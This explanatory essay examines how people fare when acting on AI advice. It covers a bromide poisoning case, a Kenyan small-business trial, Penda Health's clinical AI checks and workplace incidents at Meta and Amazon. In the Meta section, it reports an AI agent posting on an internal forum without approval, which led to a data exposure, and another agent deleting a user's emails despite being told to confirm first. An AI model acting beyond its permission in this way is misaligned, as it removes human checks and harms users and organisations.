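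A man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily on psychiatric grounds. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

The doctors did not have the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they do not know what he asked. They inferred only from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors think the answer was probably about other purposes, such as cleaning. It is not known whether he mentioned food or whether ChatGPT gave a warning that he ignored. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson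 pointed to the company's terms of service.

To learn what the man might have seen, the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but does not establish what he saw, because answers vary with the wording of the question and the earlier conversation.

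The conversation is missing, so it is impossible to say where the plan went wrong. If he asked a general question about chemistry, the answer may have been accurate, and his error was leaving out his purpose. If he said he wanted to eat the substitute, the advice was dangerous. If the answer mentioned cleaning, he misread or disregarded it. In every version he made a mistake rather than a slip. He may never have asked whether the substitute was safe to eat, which was the question that mattered, as in the fusion generator case.

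It was also hard for him to notice the harm. He later recalled acne, tiredness, poor sleep, unsteadiness and great thirst, which came on gradually and have many ordinary causes. When the poisoning became severe, it affected his mind, and he blamed his neighbour. At first he told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements. The standard blood test was misleading because it counted bromide as chloride, so his chloride level appeared far too high even though he had avoided chloride for three months.

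## Small businesses in Kenya acting on AI advice

Researchers can measure what happens after people act on business advice, because the result eventually shows up in the owner's income. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an AI adviser to about half of a group of small business owners in Kenya and tracked everyone's revenue and profit for about two months.

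### An adviser on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited owners from May 2023 through Facebook advertisements that offered a short paid survey and did not mention AI. All 640 participants had completed three surveys before the experiment began. Their median age was 26, and most had been to college. They ran food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms, internet cafés and many other businesses, typically for about a year. Monthly profits ranged from 2,650 Kenyan shillings (about $15) near the bottom to over 55,000 (about $340) near the top.

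In the study, 322 randomly chosen business owners received free, unlimited access to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers instructed the assistant to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions and to avoid costly or high-tech ones. Owners could type a number to learn more about a suggestion. The researchers also warned owners that the advice might be wrong, and encouraged them to describe their business in detail and think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

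The other 318 owners received links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization. Few people read such guides, and only one owner in the study mentioned them when describing changes to the business, so this group is a good baseline. Giving them the guides also made the owners in the other group less likely to report better results just to please the researchers.

Four later surveys asked owners for their sales and profits over the previous 7 and 30 days, and the researchers combined the answers into one index of performance. Because the figures were self-reported, an owner who started keeping proper records on the assistant's advice might report a lower profit without earning any less.

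### Losses for weak businesses, possible gains for strong ones

The assistant had no detectable effect on average. The researchers then split the owners at their median performance before the experiment. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in the version accepted by the journal Management Science, reports that the assistant made the weaker half perform nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger half perform over 15% better.

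The loss is better established than the gain. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a result, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

Subgroup results often deserve suspicion, because a researcher who divides people in enough ways will eventually find a difference. Otis and colleagues had registered only three divisions in advance: by performance, by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT. If none of these mattered, three independent tests would still have a 14% chance ($1 - 0.95^3$) of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Correcting for this raised the p-value for the division by performance from 0.01 to 0.03, which is still below 0.05. The researchers also balanced the random assignment by earlier performance, so each half is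 a smaller experiment with over 300 owners. Weak businesses tend to recover and strong ones to slip back, but this happens with or without an assistant, so it doesn't explain why the assistant's effect differed between the two halves.

The size of the effect is less certain. The gap between the two halves was 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 version and is given only as "over 0.20" in the published one. The size also depends on the scale used. The researchers had registered four versions of their index, two in shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm, and the second pair gave the weakest results. Their main analysis uses shillings because owners who report zero distort the logarithm-like scale. That reason is sound, but the exact percentages still deserve little weight.

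The estimates do not apply to every owner. About a tenth of the weaker owners with access never asked the assistant anything. If access alone had no effect on them, the average loss among the weaker owners who used the assistant was closer to 11%. Some of these users may have gained while others lost much more.

The experiment provides good evidence that the assistant hurt the weaker half of businesses on average, but much less evidence about why, because the researchers could randomly assign the assistant but not the weakness of a business. Owners of weak businesses may also have less cash, less experience or fewer customers nearby.

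### An explanation that changed

In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. They scored each question by whether its wording was closer to that of a business in serious trouble or one with few problems. One owner near the troubled end asked what to do about a beauty shop that had gone from the best-selling in the area to nearly the last. An owner at the other end had 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding into food and asked what to consider first. They suggested that even a human mentor might be unable to solve the harder problems, partly because such problems often require capital.

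The evidence for this explanation was thin. Weaker owners' questions scored only about 0.22 standard deviations closer to the troubled end (p = 0.10). By August 2024, when the project blog post *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised* (Klinger, 2024) described a new version of the paper, the researchers had changed their explanation. They now found that the stronger and weaker halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The published paper keeps this explanation.

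In one test, researchers trained a computer model to tell from an owner's questions whether the business had been weak or strong. It was right 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. It did no better with the assistant's answers.

This does not rule out the earlier explanation. If two groups differ by 0.22 standard deviations on a bell-shaped measure, even the best guess from that measure is right only about 54% of the time. The uncertainty range around the model's 49.2% was 42% to 58%, which includes 54%, so the model could easily have failed to detect a difference as small as the one in the draft. Weaker owners may have both asked slightly harder questions and chosen worse answers.

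The evidence about owners' choices comes from what they wrote about changes to their businesses. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 53% of those with it. Stronger owners with the assistant used more unusual words, which suggests changes specific to their business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* mentions an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

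Stronger owners were also much more likely to mention the assistant when describing their changes. They may have worked with it more closely, but people may also be more likely to credit advice that helped.

Discounts and advertising cannot be bad for every business. Of the stronger owners without the assistant, 55% mentioned them, a slightly higher share than among the weaker owners who had it. If these changes caused the losses, they must have suited the weaker businesses less well, or their owners must have carried them out badly.

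### Choosing worse than at random

Owners who used the assistant received over 20 suggestions each on average, and most could act on only a few. Suppose a good suggestion raises profit by 10%, a bad one lowers it by 10%, and the owner tries one. If the owner picks a good one with probability $q$, the expected change in profit is

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10 \text{ percent}$$

An owner who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 6% on average. If half the suggestions are good, an owner who picks at random breaks even.

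Poor judgement alone does not explain a loss. Users of medical chatbots kept correct suggestions about as often as chance would predict, but struggling businesses that lose money must either choose worse than chance or choose from a list in which most suggestions are bad for them. Both seem possible. Discounts are easy to understand and an owner can start them the same day, so they may appeal to owners for reasons unrelated to profit. A suggestion that is good for most shops may also be bad for most struggling ones.

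### A milk seller, a food stall and free delivery

The appendix to the published paper includes a long conversation with a milk seller from the weaker half. His supplier had raised its prices, so he raised his, and some customers left. The assistant suggested, among other things, explaining the increase, offering smaller quantities and discounting bulk purchases. When he asked for more detail, it proposed a free extra litre for anyone who bought ten, and occasional "buy one get one free" offers.

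Offers of free goods work for many businesses but can ruin a shop with thin margins. Suppose a shopkeeper buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60. He makes a profit of 100 shillings on ten litres. If he gives away an eleventh, his profit falls to 50 shillings, and he must sell twice as many batches to make up for it. With "buy one get one free", he takes in 60 shillings for two litres that cost him 100, so he loses 40 shillings on every sale.

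An ordinary discount has the same problem. If $m$ is the profit on each sale as a share of the price, and $d$ is the discount as a share of the price, sales must rise by a factor of

$$\frac{m}{m-d}$$

to keep total profit the same. With a 10% discount, the milk seller would need to sell 2.5 times as much. A business that keeps 60% of its price would need to sell only 1.2 times as much. The assistant never asked the milk seller about his margin, and he did not mention it.

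It is unclear whether he tried the discounts. He then asked what else he could sell, and chose other dairy products from the list. The assistant recommended asking customers what they wanted, starting with a small quantity and having proper storage. He reported that he had no reliable supplier and that customers did not like the new products, and later that yogurt "didn't work". The assistant then suggested cheese making, desserts, home delivery and paid workshops, most of which would require equipment, skills or time that he may not have had.

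His case does not fit neatly with the published explanation, because yogurt was a specific idea that suited a milk shop rather than a generic one. His difficulty seems to have been with supply and demand.

The other full conversation is with an owner from the stronger half, who runs a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus. The assistant suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty programme and sponsoring community events. Before spending anything, the owner replied that unusual dishes would raise prices beyond what low-income customers could afford, that community events might need capital, and that loyalty programmes were unfamiliar. The assistant then suggested cheaper versions, such as using local ingredients and paper punch cards.

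The owner tried one special meal, found the returns "quite fair", and asked about replacing the whole menu. The assistant advised adding one or two dishes at a time. When it recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner pointed out that many were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not reflect everyday trade. The owner was checking the advice against facts about the stall that the assistant could not observe. These passing customers are also a reason to doubt the loyalty programme, because someone who comes only once can't fill a punch card.

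In a third example, two owners who had the assistant both introduced free delivery. The one from the stronger half offered it only on purchases of 5,000 shillings or more. The one from the weaker half, who sold toiletries among other things, offered it to customers within range and mentioned no minimum. If a delivery costs 100 shillings, a shop that makes 500 on a large order still keeps 400, but one that makes 60 on a bottle of hair oil loses 40.

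The second owner wrote that free delivery "is really working out for me", which may be true. Otis and colleagues do not publish individual owners' profits, so these examples don't prove that advice lost money for any particular shop. But an owner can easily miss such a loss, because they see the extra customers but not the profit the shop would have made without the advice. Average monthly profit among owners without the assistant rose by about 28% during the study. If a shop's profit would have risen by that much but bad advice reduced it by 10%, it would still have risen by about 15%.

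### Judgement, cash, time and customers

The researchers favour judgement as the explanation, but their analysis of owners' choices was exploratory, and several other causes could produce the same pattern.

| Explanation | Why weak businesses would lose | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Owners choose suggestions that do not suit them | Losses shrink when an experienced adviser chooses from the same list |
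| Cash | Owners cannot afford the better suggestions, or carry them out only in part | Losses shrink when owners receive a grant but no help in choosing |
| Time | Changes cost money before they earn any, or take the owner away from customers | Losses fade over a longer study, or are largest where the owner works alone |
| Local demand | There are too few customers for a change to pay | Owners with similar skill and cash lose more where trade is poor |

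Lack of cash seems the most serious rival to human error as an explanation. Spending 1,000 shillings on advertising takes 38% of a month's profit for an owner who makes 2,650 shillings, but less than 2% for one who makes 55,000. The assistant had instructions to avoid costly ideas, but what counts as costly depends on the owner, and many of the assistant's recommendations were expensive to carry out, according to the February 2024 draft.

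Lack of cash can also look like poor judgement. A discount requires no money up front, so an owner who cannot afford new stock may choose a discount because it is the only suggestion they can act on. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving every owner the assistant and randomly adding a grant, a human adviser, both or neither. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches help, but the article does not identify that evidence.

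### Other designs and other kinds of advice

The assistant's design may affect results as much as the owners do. Klinger compares the assistant to a brainstorming engine because it produces many ideas and leaves the owner to sort them. He reported that forthcoming work by Otis had quite different results with similar owners and a differently designed assistant, but he gave no figures. More capable models than GPT-4 might also offer fewer bad suggestions, although they would still need information about an owner's margins and savings.

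There is evidence from personal finance that the questions people ask AI can affect their results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which people with little financial knowledge gave AI models less information about their situation, and following the advice left them nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), which seems to describe the same study, reports that 1,000 adults wrote the questions and that the advice would have increased savings overall.

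That does not contradict the Kenyan result. The researchers simulated the rest of each person's life and assumed that everyone followed the advice, so they left out the steps of choosing and carrying out advice, where Otis and colleagues say the problem lies.

Another approach is to help owners check what an AI system has written. Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, extended a business-planning tool to link each claim in a plan to what the owner had told it. Fourteen people at workshops in Maryland checked their plans alone, then in pairs, then as a group. Such checks could catch a wrong price or an invented product, but a plan can match everything the owner said and still recommend a discount the shop cannot afford.

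## An AI safety check in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where software checks clinicians' work during patient visits whether or not they ask for it. The shop owners, by contrast, got advice only when they thought to ask, and had to sort through it alone. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study medicine for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe independently.

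AI Consult is software built into the clinics' electronic records. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another, AI Consult sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though they don't have to change anything.

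Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case where the AI safety check worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

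### A button for clinicians who already had doubts

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button and choose what kind of feedback they wanted. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report lower use, rising from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Their interviews suggest that use was limited because clinicians tended to skip the button when a case looked familiar. Njeri, for example, would have had little reason to press it for a cold. An overconfident clinician therefore got no advice.

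Even clinicians who asked for advice often did not act on it. Penda's staff audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but in many cases clinicians had not acted on correct feedback. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. This review was less reassuring about the advice itself, although the advice on managing the patient's condition almost always agreed with local guidelines. Clinicians still changed nothing in response in 62% of visits.

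The model made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted 67 of these recommendations at least in part. When clinicians' own first notes contained a risk, the advice led them to reduce it in only about a fifth of visits (118). Follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

Clinicians seem to have followed bad advice more readily than good advice, but part of this difference may come from how the reviewers counted. In 37 of the harmful outputs, the model left out an important possible diagnosis. A clinician can adopt an omission by doing nothing, whereas removing a risk usually means changing the plan. The reviewers also looked only at the longest type of feedback, which made up 15% of uses because most clinicians preferred a one-paragraph summary.

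Clinicians rated about a third of the AI responses they received, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. A designer who relied on the ratings would have missed the problem.

### Advice before the patient hears the plan

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically, so Penda had to decide when it should call the model. Penda first tried calling it when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. If the call comes too early, the clinician may get a warning about a gap they were about to fill. Penda settled on calling the model when the clinician leaves a field, because the decision is then on the screen but the patient may not have heard it.

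The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had likewise committed to another plan before the advice came. A clinician has more time than a pilot but also has to keep the patient's trust, which may suffer if the clinician changes the plan a minute after explaining it.

Speed mattered for the same reason. When many clinicians began using AI Consult at once, responses became so slow that the advice often came too late. Engineers reduced the average delay to under three seconds. Penda also decided that a fast model would be more useful than a slower one that might do better on hard medical questions. In an early design, nothing appeared when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The green tick solved this problem.

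Better software could not help clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had left the room. The patient might already be collecting the medicine when the clinician typed the prescription and saw the alert. Penda coached these clinicians to type during the visit and wait for the check before the next step, which was a major change for some.

### How often to show red

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many unnecessary ones. Penda tried to limit it by rewriting the model's instructions, including their examples of red, yellow and green cases. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, since a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history had also triggered red alerts. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting all of them would have changed Penda's consultations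 too much, so the team relaxed that threshold.

Some alerts were unnecessary because AI Consult did not match local practice. For example, it flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Other unnecessary alerts came from a programming fault. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, AI Consult checked the notes they were still typing and could issue another red alert because the notes were unfinished.

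Red was still common after these changes. At the start of the 2025 study, the model marked at least one part of the notes red on its first check in about 45% of visits. To test the colours, Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of a visit with independent physicians' ratings.

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Physicians found a diagnostic error | Physicians found a treatment error |
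|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

A red result is therefore worth taking seriously. But a third of the visits with a green result for treatment still contained a treatment error, in a physician's judgement. A clinician who treats the green tick as clearance is showing automation bias, and the design may encourage this because it shows a sign of approval where the screen used to be blank. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whichever colour appeared.

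### Coaching clinicians to act on red

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red result unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. It could measure this for clinicians without AI Consult too, because the model checked their notes without showing them the results. During the first month of the study, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly any more of the problems than those who could not.

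OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes this partly to clinicians not knowing how important the red alerts were. Some alerts also did not appear reliably. That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda had not yet begun recording acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

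Penda began coaching clinicians in March 2025. Senior staff presented real cases in which a clinician had improved a patient's care by acting on a red alert. One skilled user at each clinic helped colleagues and gave them weekly feedback. Managers also showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with everyone else's, which surprised many of those with high rates. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Towards the end, the clinicians who had left the most alerts unresolved began leaving more unresolved again.

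Coaching probably accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it, since Penda had also just made the alerts faster and more reliable. The measure is also flawed, because clinicians can clear a red result by changing the treatment, or sometimes just by adding to the notes, and they get a worse score when they correctly override an alert. One clinician complained that AI Consult returned red for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Switching such a patient to tablets would have improved the clinician's score but made the treatment worse.

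Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits with a red result on the first check also fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall among colleagues without it. This is probably partly because they learned to avoid errors before the software pointed them out, and partly because they learned what to write to avoid a red result.

### Fewer errors on paper in 2025

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the software.

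Once coaching had begun, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, which could easily have been chance. The figures after coaching imply that clinicians made treatment errors in about 49% of visits with AI Consult and 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% and 35%. These rates are surprisingly high for clinics with a strong quality programme. They depend on what raters count as an error, and pairs of physicians who rated the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained one.

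Nearly all the researchers had a stake in the result. Of the 18 authors, 10 worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians. The physicians didn't know which group they were rating, which protects against the most obvious kind of bias, but they could see only what clinicians had written. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history, where better notes are hardest to distinguish from better care.

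Patients in the AI Consult group did not clearly do better. When Penda telephoned about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and over 60% of patients did not respond. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16 minutes instead of 13.

### A trial that measured patients' health

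In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. They randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because clinicians would probably remember what they learned from the software on earlier visits. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

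The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers called patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 records and judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better in the AI Consult group. But treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

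After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when groups are spread unevenly across clinics. The busiest clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% in the other. Suppose that the failure rate without the software would be 3% at one clinic and 1% at another, and that the software cuts both rates by a fifth. If the first clinic supplies 60% of the patients in the software group but 30% of the comparison group, the overall failure rate is 1.8% with the software and 1.6% without it.

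The 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial is consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm. It is fairly good evidence that AI Consult did not halve the failure rate. A smaller benefit could still be worth having, because the model cost about four cents a patient. If the central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, the model cost about $8 per failure avoided, not counting the software and staff time.

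### Too few failures to prevent

The simplest explanation for the result is that most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, making this point about illnesses that clear up without treatment. The error rates from 2025 support him. If physicians find a treatment error in about half of visits but treatment fails within two weeks for only about 2% of patients, most of those errors cannot be causing failures in that time. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival, who probably had more to lose from a bad decision. Some errors, such as missed high blood pressure, cause harm over years.

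If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of them, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Under the trial's planning assumptions, a study would need roughly 130,000 patients to reliably detect that drop. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, gave Michigan Public a similar number, about 139,000.

Agweyu and colleagues found a 2% failure rate without the software, the same rate they had assumed when calculating how many patients to enrol, although they say that failures were rarer than they had anticipated. They had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was a large reduction to expect from software that had prevented about one treatment error in eight.

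### Acting on part of the advice

Clinicians in the trial also often did not follow the advice fully. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. Even if those included every decision to follow the advice fully, about 65% of the other decisions would still be unjustified.

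The trial added no incentives for clinicians to use AI Consult, because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to see its effect in ordinary practice. Clinicians may have engaged with it less without Penda's earlier push. The typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but in the 2025 study clinicians with the software had spent longer with patients, apparently because they were dealing with alerts.

The groups may also have differed less than the design suggests. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of the comparison group had just used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks and may have kept some of the habits they learned from it. Clinicians in the same building also talk to each other, which may have spread those habits between the groups.

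Following the advice more closely would probably have helped some patients, but I doubt it would have changed the trial's result. Even if it had doubled the reduction in errors to about 25%, and failures had fallen in proportion, a trial would have needed about 32,000 patients to detect the difference, more than three times as many as this one had. Following the advice more closely could also have harmed some patients, since the physicians rated the advice in 4.2% of the red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

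### Better plans that may not have become better care

The physicians' ratings show that the written plans improved. Specific actions that the researchers could count did not.

| Action | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Gave or withheld antibiotics correctly for a fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure in an adult | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
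| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
| Tested a patient at risk of diabetes | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) |
| Diagnosed malnutrition in a young child | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and several of the groups are small. The results cover only a few conditions, so AI Consult may have improved care for others. Still, if clinicians were making much better decisions, one would expect some sign of it in these results. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so written plans could improve more easily without much changing for the patient.

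Patients may also have failed to carry out good plans. They had to buy and take the medicine, go for the test or return if they got worse, and the trial did not measure how many did. Even with a correct prescription, people can get the dose wrong, as the parents who mismeasured paracetamol did. These failures would shrink any benefit from a better plan, but would not remove it unless hardly anyone followed the plan.

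A finding from the 2025 study suggests that patients may sometimes find better plans harder to accept. Of the patients whom clinicians had given an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues think patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If a clinician follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may buy it somewhere else.

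## Engineers who followed AI advice at Meta and Amazon

In two incidents that became public in March 2026, engineers at Meta and Amazon acted on AI advice that was wrong. As far as anyone has reported, they did what they meant to do, so in Reason's terms these were mistakes rather than slips, and more careful execution would not have helped. Neither company has published a technical account, so the public details come from short company statements and from journalists who saw internal documents.

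### An unapproved answer on Meta's internal forum

The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that a Meta engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer was meant to be shown only to that engineer.

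| Event | What Meta confirmed | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer runs a colleague's question through an AI agent | The agent was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran in a secure development environment | The engineer did not ask it to post anything |
| The agent answers on the forum | A footer identified the answer as coming from a bot | The engineer had not approved the post |
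| An employee follows the advice | The advice was inaccurate, and the agent did nothing except post it | The employee was the one who had asked the question |
| Staff can see data they have no authorisation to see | "No user data was mishandled" | The data included sensitive company and user information, and the access lasted about two hours |
| Meta closes the access | It found no evidence that anyone had exploited it | Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level of severity |

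The Verge says only that "an employee" acted on the advice, while The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) and Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta* identify this employee as the person who asked the original question. Meta has not disclosed how much data was exposed or how many people could see it. No one has published the question or the answer, so it is impossible to say how obvious the error was. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* describes a "domino effect" after the employee followed the advice. If so, the harm may have been several steps removed from the change and therefore hard to foresee.

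OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, calls the agent "rogue", as do several headlines. The agent did post without approval, but a person made the change that exposed the data, and the agent only advised on that change. A month earlier, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had described a case in which an agent did the damage itself. She had connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her messages anyway.

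The unapproved post still mattered because it removed a possible check. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who requested it, that engineer could have tested it or decided not to share it. It is unclear how much this would have helped, since the engineer may not have known the right answer and might have pasted the agent's answer into the forum without reading it.

### An outdated wiki and a week of outages at Amazon

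Amazon's shopping website had several outages in early March. Amazon says that in one of the incidents an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It does not give the date, name the tool or describe the change the engineer made.

The press accounts rely on leaked documents. NDTV summarises a report by Business Insider, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises reports by the Financial Times and CNBC.

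| Date in 2026 | Amazon's account | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | No separate account of this day | Customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was part of the cause. There were about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders |
| 5 March | "A software code deployment" caused the outage | For about six hours, customers could not check out or see prices. Someone had changed the live system without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders |
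| 10 March | A routine weekly meeting reviewed the recent outages | Managers held a "deep dive" into the outages. An early version of the meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and someone deleted this beforehand |
| By 12 March | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code or Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business | Managers planned closer review of changes to critical systems |

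The wiki advice probably contributed to the disruption on 2 March, but nobody has confirmed the link. Amazon accepts that AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents, and the internal documents reportedly connect Q with that day.

A change that bypassed the approval process reportedly caused the much larger outage of 5 March, and no published evidence connects that change with AI advice. Some coverage nevertheless connects the advice to this outage instead of the smaller one. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, describes the six-hour outage, gives the outdated wiki as the root cause and then lists the lost orders.

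Amazon's denial and the deleted phrase may both be accurate, because a change that an engineer writes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written. Amazon was also describing about a week of outages, while the deleted phrase referred to a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The absence of AI-written code is weak evidence that AI advice is safe, since an engineer can write all the code for a change while following an AI's wrong recommendation.

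### How an old page becomes new advice

Workplace AI tools often search a company's documents for relevant passages and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer. Amazon has not said whether its tool works this way. If it does, the wiki page may have been accurate until the system changed. The word "inferred" could also mean that the tool drew a conclusion the page never stated.

An engineer who read the page directly might have noticed that nobody had edited it for years, or that it mentioned equipment Amazon no longer used. An AI's answer based on the page can leave out these signs, so the reader can't tell whether the source is a week old or five years old.

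Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone changes the system in a way that makes a page wrong, and nobody updates the page. The probability that the page is still right is $0.98^6$, or about 89%, after six months and $0.98^{36}$, or about 48%, after three years. An engineer who knew the page's age would have good reason to trust an answer based on the three-year-old page less, but one who saw only the answer would probably trust both about equally, especially if the tool had been right about well-maintained systems.

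### What the engineers could have checked, and at what cost

At Amazon, the quickest check would have been to see when someone had last edited the wiki page. This takes a minute or two if the tool links to its source, and much longer if the engineer has to find the page. An old date would have been a reason to ask the team that ran the system, though it would not have shown that the advice was wrong. Asking might have taken hours, depending on who was available. The engineer could also have tried the change on a small share of customers first, which would have limited the damage even if nobody had doubted the advice.

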